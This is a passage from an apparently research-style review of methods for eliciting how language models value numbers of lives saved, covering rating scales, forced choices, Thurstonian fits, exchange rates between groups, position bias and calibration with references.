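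| Lives saved | Proportional | Exponent of 1/3 | Equal step for each tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 2 | 17 |
| 100 | 0 | 5 | 33 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 22 | 67 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 46 | 83 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A power curve that rates one life at least 1 and a million lives at most 100 can have an exponent of at most one third. If a model's ratings are to reflect every difference, they therefore have to rise much more slowly than the number of lives. The ratings in the last column do this most evenly, but they can't show on their own whether a model produced them because each tenfold increase adds the same value or because it treated logarithms as the only sensible way to use the scale.

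In separate evaluation, the model can't leave room on the scale for larger numbers it hasn't seen, so it might rate 1,000 lives at 90. In joint evaluation, the same 1,000 lives might get 0 next to a million and 100 next to a single life. Much of the difference between the modes on a bounded scale could therefore come from how the model spreads the numbers it sees across that scale.

One remedy is to use bounded ratings only over narrow ranges, such as 1 to 100 lives, where proportional ratings fit exactly. Scores with no maximum can cover the full range, but the model may use a different unit in each separate prompt, which adds noise. Allowing decimals helps only if the model uses them. Researchers should fit the power curve to the bounded ratings directly rather than to their logarithms, because zero has no logarithm and dropping the zeros would remove the answers that a proportional model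 gives to small numbers.

Negative numbers on the scale may matter too. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, models' scores depended most on the choice of scale when they rated toxicity, particularly on whether the scale included negative numbers. Toxicity runs from none upwards, as does the number of lives saved, while the other two qualities in the study run between two opposites. People tend to read the bottom of a scale from -5 to 5 as the opposite of the quality, and the bottom of a scale from 0 to 10 as its absence. On a scale from -50 to 50, like Marks and Vollberg's, a model might likewise reserve the lower half for deaths and fit every number of lives saved into the upper half. More reasoning made the open models in the toxicity study less sensitive to the scale, so the reasoning setting could change an exponent by changing how a model handles the scale.

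### Position bias in forced choices

Forced choices have no ceiling, but a model may choose an option because of its position. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* shows that averaging over both orders, the usual precaution, can hide this bias. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" in all 20 draws for each order of the options. Averaging gave each option 50%, as it would for a model with no preference between them.

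With lives, that mistake would look like complete insensitivity to number. A model that always answers "B" would choose 10,000 lives over 100 exactly half the time, and a researcher who saw only the average would conclude that it valued them equally. A weaker position bias could also mislead. Suppose a model picks the same letter regardless of the numbers 40% of the time, and otherwise picks the larger number. It would choose the larger number 80% of the time whether the pair was 1 and 10 or 1 and a million, so its preference would look moderate and unaffected by the size of the gap.

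Reporting results separately for each option order largely distinguishes position bias from indifference. A model that always answers "B" picks the larger number 100% of the time when it is option B and 0% of the time when it is option A, while an indifferent model picks it about half the time in both positions. Pairs such as 1 and 1,000,000 are a useful check, because an even split on them is much more likely to come from position bias than from a considered judgment that the two outcomes are equally good.

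Claude Opus 4.8 mostly gave the same letter in both orders of the options on 11 of the 18 dilemmas, and DeepSeek V4 Flash did so on all 18. A model with no preference would do this by chance on about a third of them. For Claude Opus 4.8, the share varied with the setup. It was 61% through a subscription tool, 39% through the programming interface and 22% with reasoning switched on.

Reasoning can therefore make forced choices look more sensitive to the number of lives just by reducing position bias, even if the model values the lives no differently. To rule this out, researchers would have to report how often the model picks the same letter after the options are swapped, under each reasoning setting. They would also have to check whether reasoning still makes choices more sensitive among the pairs where the model picks the same number of lives in both orders.

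## What do side-by-side choices reveal about the value of more lives?

Forced choices show which outcome a model prefers, but researchers have to add assumptions about noise to estimate how strong that preference is. Those assumptions can determine the shape of the valuation curve before any data on lives are collected.

### From choices to utilities

Mazeika and colleagues released their study in February 2025, and its best-known results concern GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They generally asked each forced-choice question ten times with the two options in each order. They estimated the probability that the model would choose an outcome as the share of the 20 answers in which it did.

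500 outcomes make 124,750 possible pairs, so they asked about only some of them, by default around 9,000. They started with random pairs, computed rough utilities, and then added pairs whose utilities looked close and which had rarely come up so far.

The Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, treats the utility of an outcome as a random draw that varies from one question to the next. For outcome x, the draws follow a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The language model picks x over y whenever the draw for x is higher. The difference between two independent normal draws is also normal, with mean μ(x) − μ(y) and variance σ²(x) + σ²(y), so

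P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Equal means give a probability of one half. A computer searches for the means and variances that best reproduce the observed choices, and the means are the utilities.

Adding 10 to every mean, or doubling every mean and every σ, would leave all the probabilities unchanged. The zero point and the unit are therefore arbitrary, so an outcome with a utility of 2 isn't twice as good as one with a utility of 1.

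Mazeika and colleagues report, in a later version of their paper for the NeurIPS conference, that the fitted utilities predicted GPT-4o's favoured outcome in 92.0% of pairs left out of the fit. A simulated model that answered at random scored 50.3%, so GPT-4o's choices clearly have a structure. But a prediction counts as correct whenever it matches the favoured outcome, whether the model favoured that outcome 55% of the time or always. The score therefore tests whether the utilities put the outcomes in the right order, but doesn't test the distances between them.

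Averaging over both orders is more contentious. When GPT-4o had no clear favourite, it often answered "A" in both orders, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet often answered "B". Mazeika and colleagues read this as the models' way of expressing indifference, because pooling the two orders made the fitted utilities much better at predicting held-out choices. That is a reasonable argument for pooling, but it doesn't rule out the position bias described in the previous section, because pooling would probably improve the predictions then too.

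### Always choosing more lives doesn't make value proportional

The formula is simplest when every outcome is equally noisy. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) fits utilities in this way, with every σ fixed at 1, which gives

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √2 )

A utility gap of one unit then means choosing the better outcome about 76% of the time, since Φ(0.71) ≈ 0.76.

Suppose a language model picks the larger number of lives 76% of the time whenever it is double the smaller one, whether the pair is 1 and 2 or 100,000 and 200,000. Each doubling must then add one unit of utility:

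μ(N) = μ(1) + log₂ N

More lives always have a higher average utility on this curve, and the model would pick 1,024 lives over one practically every time, but value is far from proportional to the number of lives. Going from 1 life to 1,024 takes ten doublings and adds ten units. Another ten doublings, to about a million lives, add only ten more units, although they save roughly a thousand times as many additional people.

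Proportional value would look quite different under the same noise. The last column below sets 100 lives equal to one unit.

| Pair | Larger number chosen, logarithmic value | Larger number chosen, proportional value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 lives | 76% | 50.3% |
| 10 or 20 lives | 76% | 53% |
| 100 or 200 lives | 76% | 76% |
| 1,000 or 2,000 lives | 76% | Almost 100% |

If a model valued lives in proportion to their number, with the same amount of noise at every number, it would choose almost at random between one life and two but would hardly ever choose 1,000 over 2,000.

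The table is useful only if the model sometimes picks the smaller number. If it picks the larger number 100% of the time in every pair, the fit keeps improving as the utilities move further apart. A logarithmic curve then fits as well as a straight line, provided it is steep enough. The data determine only the order of the utilities, and their spacing depends on whatever stops the fitting procedure from moving them ever further apart.

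Recent results come close to this. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* repeated the method on seven newer models, set to give the same answer each time they were asked the same question. Within a given religion, species or country, fitted utility rose almost perfectly with the number saved (an average rank correlation of 0.9998, where 1 is perfect). For DeepSeek V3.2, saving one Christian had a utility of −2.57 and saving 1,000 had a utility of +2.49, a gap of about five units. If every σ were 1, a model with that gap would choose to save the thousand 99.98% of the time. A gap of 5,000 units would produce almost the same choices between those two outcomes.

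Comparisons with other goods can add information about the spacing, but the result then depends on which goods are in the set. The same study fitted religions and animals separately. For Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, the three highest outcomes in the religion set all saved 1,000 people and the three lowest all saved one, so the difference in the number of lives spanned the whole scale. In the animal set, saving 60 humans had a utility of +2.36 and saving two humans came next at +1.82. Saving thirty times as many people added only 0.54 units, about an eighth of the distance between the best and worst outcomes in that set. One likely reason is that Kimi preferred either number of humans to almost any number of animals, which left few close comparisons that could separate two humans from 60. The units of the two fits aren't strictly comparable, but the contrast is large enough to cast doubt on any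 single curve for "the value of lives".

### The noise assumption and the shape of the curve

Even a steady 76% doesn't show that value grows logarithmically with the number of lives. Suppose value is exactly proportional to the number of lives, N, but the model's errors are proportional too, so that it might be off by 30% rather than by 30 lives. Each judgment is then N multiplied by a random factor. Taking logarithms turns this into log N plus noise without changing which of two judgments is higher. Linear value with proportional errors and logarithmic value with constant noise can therefore predict the same probability for every pair, and no number of forced choices between outcomes that are certain would distinguish them.

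Some researchers do use a multiplicative scale. *UtilityBench* (2026), which weighs a language model's errors by their cost, relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a close relative of Thurstone's. It gives each item a positive worth w, and

P(x over y) = w(x) / (w(x) + w(y))

The statistical fit gives each option a score on a logarithmic scale, and *UtilityBench* treats the exponential of the difference between two scores as the ratio of the options' values.

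If the odds of choosing an option equal the ratio of the two options' worth, a model that chooses twice as many lives 76% of the time, or at odds of about 3.2 to 1, would value them 3.2 times as much. Worth would then grow as N^1.66, which is faster than proportionally, rather than logarithmically. If the model chose the doubled number two-thirds of the time, worth would grow in exact proportion to the number of lives. The choices can't show which scale is right, so anyone who reports a logarithmic utility from choices should also report the noise assumption behind it.

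Gambles avoid this problem because they force a model to weigh one difference in value against another. For example, a model might choose between saving 100 people for certain and an even chance of saving either 10 or 1,000. Suppose it maximises average value. If value is logarithmic in the number of people saved, the model should be indifferent, because 100 is ten times 10 and 1,000 is ten times 100. If value is proportional to that number, it should prefer the gamble, which saves 505 people on average.

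Mazeika and colleagues also asked models about gambles, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. In more capable models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its possible outcomes. This is some evidence that distances on their utility scale are meaningful. But they report an average error over gambles in general, which can't show how quickly the value of additional lives declines. A model may also refuse to gamble with lives for reasons unrelated to how much it values each number of lives. And gambles can imply a very different curve from ratings, as gpt-5-nano's answers about money did.

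### Logarithmic curves and exchange rates

To compare different goods, Mazeika and colleagues asked about several quantities of each, such as various numbers of people from a given country saved from terminal illness. They then fitted a curve to the utilities of each good X:

U(N) = a ln N + b

Here b is the utility of a single unit, and each doubling of N adds about 0.69a.

The researchers first estimated a separate utility for each quantity, without imposing a curve. One of them later argued that the close logarithmic fit was therefore a finding in its own right. However, the fit describes estimated utilities, which already depend on the assumption of additive noise. The team also excluded any good whose mean squared error exceeded 0.05, equivalent to a typical error of about 0.22 units, so the published exchange rates come only from goods whose utilities fit a logarithmic curve closely.

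If two goods have the same slope a, the quantities N₁ and N₂ are equally good when

a ln N₁ + b₁ = a ln N₂ + b₂

Rearranging gives the exchange rate, the number of units of good 2 that equal one unit of good 1:

N₂ / N₁ = exp( (b₁ − b₂) / a )

For example, a gap of 1 between b₁ and b₂ with a slope of 0.43 gives an exchange rate of about 10. Twice the slope would reduce it to about 3.2, so flatter curves turn the same gap into a larger rate. If the slopes differ, the rate changes with the number of lives:

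N₂ = N₁^(a₁/a₂) × exp( (b₁ − b₂) / a₂ )

In that case no single figure can describe the trade-off.

Mazeika and colleagues reported that, in GPT-4o's choices, roughly ten American lives equalled one Japanese life, and roughly ten Christian lives equalled one atheist life. These figures attracted a lot of attention, partly because the model's answer to a direct question might contradict them.

An exchange rate requires fewer assumptions than a valuation curve. It is a point of indifference, and stretching the utility scale doesn't move it. If GPT-4o is equally likely to pick one Japanese life or ten American lives, the rate is ten whether value grows logarithmically or in proportion to the number of lives. Researchers can check the rate by offering the model that choice. The curve matters more when the point of indifference falls outside the quantities they tested, because they then have to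 extrapolate.

A rate of ten also doesn't mean that the model values each American life at a tenth of a Japanese life. That would follow only if value were proportional to the number of lives. If value grows logarithmically with the number of lives, the tenth American life adds far less than the first.

### The dispute over what the options mean

One critic, who reran the experiments with the published code, objected that the prompt presents the options as observations about the state of the world rather than asking the model to save anyone. The model may therefore treat the options as news and choose the better news. Hearing that someone in Nigeria has recovered from malaria is plainly good, since malaria is common there. The same report about an American is more ambiguous because it may mean the disease is spreading in a country where it is rare, so a model could prefer the first report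 without placing a lower value on American lives.

The critic then rewrote the options to state what would happen to both groups. Instead of choosing between "600 Christians saved" and "500 Muslims saved", the model chose whether 600 Christians would live and 500 Muslims die, or 500 Muslims would live and 600 Christians die. With this wording, GPT-4o's exchange rates moved much closer to 1.

| Exchange rate for GPT-4o | Original wording | Both groups' fates stated |
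|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| Japanese lives per Nigerian life | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Atheist lives per Muslim life | 1.6 | 1.3 |

One of the researchers replied that the team had deliberately chosen the wording so that the model would evaluate the state of the world each observation implied. On this view, the rewritten options describe different states, so the change in utilities isn't surprising. The researcher also pointed out that the experiment concerned terminal illness rather than malaria. People die of terminal illness everywhere, so a report of it reveals little about a country. Adding that the people "would otherwise die" had barely changed the size of the utilities.

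The critic doubted that the published figures came from prompts with that phrase. The critic also asked why stating both outcomes shrank the gaps so much if the original choice was already clear.

The researcher conceded that models don't have a single utility function. The team had found that exchange rates came much closer to 1 when models could reason before answering, and the researcher compared this to the difference between people's quick reactions and their considered judgments. The concession matters to anyone who wants to apply the rates, because a model making a real decision about lives would probably reason first.

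The critic has the stronger case on the size of the exchange rates, because a rate that falls from 6.2 to 1.7 when the trade-off becomes explicit can't be a fixed property of the model. The direction of the preferences is harder to dismiss, since it stayed the same for all four when the wording changed. The idea that a model reads the options as news also doesn't easily explain why it would rank Christians below atheists, given that both groups get terminal illnesses.

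Labels also seem to matter. In a later rerun of the method with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, "undocumented immigrants" was the most valued immigration category and "illegal aliens" the second least valued. The two terms describe largely the same people, so the utilities must partly reflect the words' connotations.

Other critics doubted that answers to such questions predict what GPT-4o would advise in a war or recommend to a charity. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* gives some support to this kind of doubt. It found that promising models an outcome they had ranked highly didn't make them write any better.

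In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested how much the surrounding task changes a model's utilities. Five models chose between 50 outcomes, either with no task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall ranking was stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between tasks. The ranking of outcomes about human life was less stable. For one of Alibaba's Qwen models, the correlation between the two least similar tasks was 0.42.

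For the median pair of outcomes, the exchange rate in one task was 2.47 times the rate in another. These rates differ from the ones in the dispute because Trhlik and colleagues divide one fitted utility by another, with "no change" set to zero. On a logarithmic curve, a modest change in this ratio can mean a very large change in lives. In the earlier example, if one life has a utility of zero, doubling the utility from 10 to 20 units raises the number of lives from about 1,000 to about a million.

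The models in this study also reasoned before choosing, so reasoning doesn't by itself make utilities stable, even if it brings groups closer together. The study provides no evidence about the shape of the valuation curve, because every outcome about human life involved a single death or a single year of life.

### One ordering or several

A Thurstonian model assumes that a language model has one ordering of outcomes, which noise sometimes obscures. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this kind of assumption on seven open-weight models, using 50 items in each of four tasks: moral dilemmas, jokes, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes.

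If a model has one ordering of the items and every item is equally noisy, then a model that usually picks A over B and B over C should pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. The models violated this rule by more than chance could explain in nearly every case, even when the wording and the order of the options stayed the same. For example, when asked who should be sacrificed to a runaway car, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete.

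Mazeika and colleagues let the variance differ between outcomes, which permits some violations of the rule but not a full cycle like the one with the athlete. Under the Thurstonian formula, the outcome with the higher mean is always the more likely choice. A cycle would therefore require the first mean to be higher than the second, the second higher than the third, and the third higher than the first, which is impossible.

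Chawla and colleagues therefore fitted a mixture, in which each answer comes from one of up to five orderings or from a random pick. The mixture usually predicted left-out pairs at least as well as a single ordering did, and it improved predictions most on moral dilemmas and half-lives. The number of orderings varied a lot. On the moral dilemmas, one was enough for Google's Gemma 4 31B, while DeepSeek-R1 14B used nearly all five. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that errors shared between related items could produce the same pattern as several orderings.

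Their dilemmas concern who should die, not how many. Models' answers are probably much more consistent when the choice is about numbers, since fitted utility rises so consistently with the number saved. But mixing different ways of answering could still distort the valuation curve. Suppose a model picks the larger number in 52% of its answers, and in the other 48% treats any rescue as equally good and picks at random. It would choose the doubled number 76% of the time whatever the starting number, exactly like the model with logarithmic values. But it would also choose a million lives over one only 76% of the time, while the logarithmic model would almost always choose the million. Researchers therefore need widely spaced pairs to tell the two apart.

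## What goes wrong when utilities are elicited one item at a time?

A researcher can ask a model to rate each outcome in its own prompt and use the ratings as utilities. This seems simpler than using forced choices because it requires no assumptions about noise. But if the ratings barely rise with the number of lives, they will distort anything calculated from them.

Nobody has measured how steeply models' ratings rise with the number of lives when each number is rated separately, so the calculations below use invented curves. Most assume a magnitude exponent of 0.1, within the range of 0.01 to 0.37 that Marks and Vollberg found when models rated small sums of money one at a time.

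### Noise can outweigh thousands of lives

On a flat curve, a small difference in rating corresponds to a large difference in lives. Multiplying a rating by r requires multiplying the number of lives by r^(1/ρ), where ρ is the curve's exponent. With an exponent of 0.1, a 10% higher rating requires 2.6 times as many lives.

Models' ratings can easily vary by that much at random. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, two OpenAI models scored the same answers 50 times each on a scale from 1 to 10. A single score had a 95% margin of error of 1.2 points, and random variation made up 45% of the variance in scores. Those scores measured the quality of text, but suppose a model's ratings of lives were equally noisy and its average rating for saving 1,000 people was 8. The table shows the range of numbers of people whose average ratings would be within 1.2 points of 8.

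| Exponent | Fewest lives | Most lives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 850 | 1,150 |
| 0.2 | 440 | 2,000 |
| 0.1 | 200 | 4,000 |
| 0.05 | 39 | 16,000 |

Averaging 16 ratings would cut the margin of error to 0.3 points. It wouldn't help if the model gave both numbers the same rating every time, and it wouldn't remove the effects of wording. With an exponent of 0.1, saving 3.2 times as many people would raise a rating from 80 to 90 on a 100-point scale. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* found a shift of about that size when one feature of the scale changed.

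Even trivial changes to a question's format can shift a model's answers. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five models questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the possible answers, or asked for the number of an answer instead of its text. These changes often moved the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries. Researchers can keep such shifts out of a comparison between two numbers of lives by using the same wording for both, but another wording might still produce a different curve.

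### Splitting one rescue into many

People who have a rating for each outcome may want to add them up, for instance to compare two programmes that each lead to several rescues. Suppose one rescue of N people is worth N^ρ. If the same people are saved in k equal rescues, the total is

k × (N/k)^ρ = k^(1−ρ) × N^ρ

With an exponent of 0.1, splitting a rescue of 10,000 people into 100 rescues of 100 makes the total value 63 times as large, although no more people survive. Three rescues of one person each would have a total value of 3, more than the 2.51 for saving 10,000 people at once. The same arithmetic applies to deaths, so a planner minimising the total would prefer one accident that killed 10,000 people to three accidents that killed one person each.

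The problem arises partly from adding ratings that were elicited separately. A rating of 2.51 might describe how good it is overall that 10,000 people survive. The value of several rescues would then depend only on the total number saved. A model might well give "100 rescues of 100 people each" the same rating as one rescue of 10,000, and this would be easy to check. But if researchers add the ratings of separate rescues, a programme's score will depend on how they divide it up, unless value is proportional to the number of lives.

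Adding the utilities from forced choices is even less meaningful, because their zero point is arbitrary. Raising every utility by one unit would add 100 units to a programme of 100 rescues but only one to a programme of one rescue.

### Small certainties and large gambles

To choose between uncertain outcomes, an agent can multiply the value of each outcome by its probability. If saving nobody is worth zero, a probability p of saving N people is as good as saving M people for certain when

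M = p^(1/ρ) × N

The table applies this to an even chance of saving 10,000 people or nobody.

| Exponent | Equally good number saved for certain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 |
| 0.5 | 2,500 |
| 0.2 | 313 |
| 0.1 | 10 |

With an exponent of 0.1, an agent would value a 90% chance of saving 10,000 people no more than saving about 3,500 for certain. If deaths follow the same curve, the preference for certainty reverses, and the agent would accept a 50% chance of 10,000 deaths to avoid the certain deaths of 10 people.

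Models' choices about money are very different from this. When a gamble and a guaranteed amount had the same average payout, most of the models Marks and Vollberg tested preferred the guaranteed amount, taking the gamble only 11% to 38% of the time. But gpt-5-nano and four other models took nearly all the gambles that were worth more on average than the guaranteed amount, despite their flat separate ratings. The danger is therefore greatest when someone builds a model's separate ratings into a decision procedure, because the procedure could make choices the model would reject.

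### Why flat curves inflate exchange rates

If utility curves are logarithmic, the exchange rate between two groups depends on the gap between their curves divided by the slope. Suppose the curve for group A is 0.7 units above the curve for group B at every number of lives. If the slope is 0.7 per natural-log unit, saving one person in group A is worth as much as saving 2.7 in group B. If the slope is 0.35, the rate is 7.4.

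| Slope | Exchange rate | Rate if the slope is off by 0.1 either way |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 2.4 to 3.2 |
| 0.35 | 7.4 | 4.7 to 16 |
| 0.175 | 55 | 13 to 11,000 |

The gap between the groups is the same in every row, so a flatter response to number can make an unchanged gap look much larger. A flatter response also makes the exchange rate extremely sensitive to small errors in the slope.

Eliciting utilities one item at a time raises the exchange rate between groups only if it flattens the model's response to number more than its response to group. Halving every value would halve both the gap between groups and the slope for number, so an exchange rate of 2.7 would stay at 2.7. Separate evaluation could flatten the slope more if a nationality is easier to judge alone than a number is. But it could also shrink the gap, because a model that sees only one group has no occasion to favour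 it over another. In Erlandsson's experiments, people favoured projects for women over projects for men only when they had to choose. Researchers who report an exchange rate should therefore also report the gap and the slope, so that readers can see whether a large rate comes from a large gap or a shallow slope.

### What separate scores miss when models grade text

A model's separate ratings might be flat because it can't tell the outcomes apart, or because its ratings don't express differences it can detect. Studies of models that grade text help distinguish these possibilities. They concern the quality of answers, not lives, but they often have a reference standard to check the grades against.

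In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 judged 7,000 pairs of answers, both by scoring each answer separately and by comparing the two directly. About 60% of the pairs tied on separate scores, compared with 4% in direct comparisons. When one answer was better but the scores tied, direct comparison usually picked the right one. Its accuracy rose from 66% when the answers were close in quality to 94% when they were far apart, so some pairs tied on separate scores even though GPT-5 could tell quite easily which answer was better.

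Some models lose less than this. The study also used separate scores from five models to pick the best of four answers. GPT-5.2's scores achieved 69% of the possible improvement over a random pick, while Llama 3.3 70B's achieved 19%. In a stricter test that compared every pair among four answers and took the cost into account, comparison did worse than separate scoring for both GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.

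*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song et al., 2025) measured how often language models' scores from 1 to 5 conflicted with their side-by-side verdicts. Among four main judges, the rate ranged from 23% of pairs for Llama 3.1 70B to 37% for the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B. These figures include pairs where the scores tied but the comparison produced a winner, so the coarse scale, rather than contradictory judgments, may explain many of the conflicts.

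The winner of a comparison isn't always evidence of a real difference. *The Coin Flip Judge?* used pairs of good answers with nearly equal average scores and repeated each comparison 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority, and for 8 of the 29 questions the share was above 20%. Rewording the prompt changed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested. It took 11 repeats for the majority verdict to match that of all 50 with 95% probability.

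A tie is sometimes correct, as when two answers follow formatting instructions equally well. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* tested models as judges of such pairs. Separate scores tied on 85% to 93% of them, but direct comparisons tied on only 2% to 7%, even though the judges could declare a tie. In another test, the researchers rewrote the losing answer to be more assertive, wordy or flattering. This reversed about 35% of direct comparisons and 9% of the preferences based on separate scores. The separate scores may have been more stable partly because they were less sensitive to differences of any kind, including differences in tone.

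A tie between saving 1,000 people and saving 10,000 is hard to defend, so GPT-5's tied scores are the better analogy for numbers of lives. For equal numbers of people from two countries, a tie may be right, and forcing a choice could turn a very slight preference into a group difference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) allowed 24 models to answer "equal preference" or "depends" to questions about their values, and they did so between 48% and 100% of the time. Khan and colleagues report that broad findings from Mazeika and colleagues' study did not replicate when indifference was an allowed answer.

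Inconsistent choices on close pairs do little harm if the goal is only to rank outcomes. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had models compare school texts by how easy they were to understand. Gemma 3 4B chose the same text in both orders only 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4 nano 78% of the time. Their overall rankings matched the teachers' ranking about equally well (correlations of 0.68 and 0.69), because most of Gemma's inconsistency was on close pairs. This is less reassuring for exchange rates, because estimating them requires the distances between outcomes, which researchers infer largely from how often a model picks each option in a close pair.

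### Giving the model something to compare with

The easiest remedy, since it requires no extra prompts, is to define the ends of the scale, for example with 0 as saving nobody and 100 as saving a million people. The closest evidence is discouraging. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* described the bottom, middle and top of the scale in words in every prompt, and the scores still shifted when the scale changed. Adding a detailed rubric didn't help. Exact numbers of lives might work better than words, but nobody has tested this. They also make every rating depend on the chosen maximum. If a model rates in proportion to the number of lives saved, raising the maximum from a million lives to a billion would divide its ratings by a thousand.

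Another option is to put the same reference outcome in every prompt, such as a statement that saving 1,000 people has a rating of 50. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes a version for grading text, in which the model scores one example and the researchers insert it, with its score, into later prompts. The example's score comes from a single run, so any error in that score can carry over to the others. Researchers asking about numbers of lives could avoid this by setting the reference rating themselves.

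*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports that seeing a reference answer raised the accuracy of separate scoring of text from 67.8% to 73.6% across 11 open models. The improvement may not carry over to numbers of lives, because a reference answer can show a judge what a good response contains, while a reference rescue of 1,000 people provides only a point of comparison.

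The results can also depend heavily on which reference researchers choose. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) ranked 22 models by comparing their answers with those of a single reference model, and tried each of the 22 as the reference. With one judge, a middling reference gave a ranking very close to the one from comparing all pairs (correlation 0.96). OpenAI's o3, the strongest model, was the worst reference (0.82). It beat all the others on about 500 of the 750 questions, so those questions couldn't be used to tell the others apart.

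A rescue of a million people would be a poor reference for the same reason, since every smaller rescue would look minor beside it. No single reference is comparable in value to every rescue from one person to a million, so researchers would probably need several. But *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that adding an option clearly inferior to one already on offer routinely changed the odds between the original options, so extra references can affect the choices researchers are trying to measure.

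Showing the items in small random sets makes the ratings depend less on any one reference. A prompt might show four numbers of lives picked at random and ask for a rating of each, so that across prompts every number appears alongside many different others. This method has the most direct support, because showing all the outcomes in one list made the money ratings of two models almost proportional. But that list had 40 outcomes, and nobody has shown that four would be enough. A number's average rating would also still depend on the pool, since 1,000 lives will look small if most of the other numbers are larger.

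Eliciting ratings in sets can make them respond more to number, but it could also change how a model weighs lives saved against deaths. In separate prompts, kimi-k2.5 rated a £1 gain as more intense than a £1 loss, but in the list it rated the loss as slightly more intense. Researchers could avoid ratings by asking only for the best and worst outcome in each set. *You are an expert annotator* (2024) tried this method with GPT-3.5 on the emotional intensity of texts. In a set of four, the two picks determine the order of five of the six pairs, but with numbers of lives they would mostly confirm that the model prefers saving more lives to saving fewer.

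Asking for an open-ended quantity removes the ceiling on answers without adding a comparison. It can also produce usable answers when other formats fail. In Alexander and Kling's water survey, GPT-4o mini voted yes 87% of the time at the highest tax, so its votes showed little about how much it valued a policy. When asked for the highest tax worth paying, it gave median answers from $400 to $1,200. The drawback is that the unit is unstable, and if it varied with the number of lives, it would distort the curve. Nobody has tested whether open-ended answers make separate valuations of lives steeper.

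Researchers can also get more detail from a separate rating by averaging all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. This average can differ between two outcomes that would both receive an 85. When Wang and colleagues combined this method with a 100-point scale, conflicts between scores and comparisons fell from 23% to 15% for Llama 3.1 70B and from 28% to 23% for GPT-4o. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) found that separate scoring could match or beat pairwise comparison, but only with this kind of weighting. The method requires access to the model's probabilities, and it can break ties without making ratings rise much faster with the number of lives. For example, weighted ratings of 85.1 for 1,000 lives and 85.4 for 10,000 would be in the right order but nearly equal.

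### Using comparisons to calibrate ratings

Direct comparisons can correct separate ratings instead of replacing them. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) describes a method by Yan and colleagues that changes the ratings as little as possible until they fit the order from comparisons. With lives, this would correct the order of the ratings, but they would still rise too little with the number of lives. Suppose a model rates 100, 1,000 and 10,000 lives at 85, 86 and 84. The smallest adjustment that removes the reversal sets all three ratings to 85.

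Stretching the scale doesn't recover lost distinctions either, because tied scores stay tied. The GPT-5 study adjusted several judges' scores to fit the reference standard without changing their order. The overall correlation rose by about 23%, but the scores became no better at picking the best answer.

*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* takes the opposite approach. It keeps the results of the comparisons and uses yes-or-no criteria shared by all the questions to put them on a common scale. For lives, shared outcomes could do the same job:

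v = α + τ × u

An outcome's utility u within one set of comparisons can be converted to its value v on a common scale with v = α + τu, where α and τ are the offset and stretch for that set. Two outcomes that appear in every set are enough to find α and τ. For example, if the shared outcomes have utilities of 0 and 1 in one set but −1 and 1 on the common scale, then α is −1 and τ is 2. This method would help with utilities that researchers fit separately for religions and animals, whose units aren't otherwise comparable. Nobody has tested the method on lives, and an error in the utility of either shared outcome would distort the whole set. The spacing within each set would still depend on the assumed noise.

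Comparing every pair in a large set takes many judgments. Don-Yehiya and colleagues needed 173,250 from each judge to compare all pairs of their 22 models, but only about 16,500 to compare the models with a single reference. Seven numbers of lives make only 21 pairs, or 42 prompts if each pair is shown in both orders, so the number of judgments becomes a serious problem only when researchers add many groups or other goods.

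Refusals cause a less obvious problem. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* counts each unusable answer as half a vote for each option. If a model refused a fifth of the questions about lives and always picked the larger number in the rest, this rule would record it as choosing the larger number 90% of the time. The refusals would therefore bring the fitted utilities closer together, even though the model never chose to save fewer people.

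## Which kind of judgment better shows what a model values?

Suppose a model gives 100 lives and 10,000 lives nearly the same rating in separate prompts, but very different ratings when it sees both. Which ratings better show what it values depends on what someone wants to know. An aid agency that uses the model to screen requests for emergency flights needs to predict how it will screen them. The model's developer might care more about which ratings it would keep after seeing them all. No experiment on the model can settle whether it ought to value 10,000 lives a hundred times as much as 100.

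### The case for comparison

The main argument for joint evaluation is that a person or model can't weigh a number properly without knowing how to interpret it. Once people see both numbers, most favour saving more lives, and presumably few would go back to valuing two lives as highly as five.

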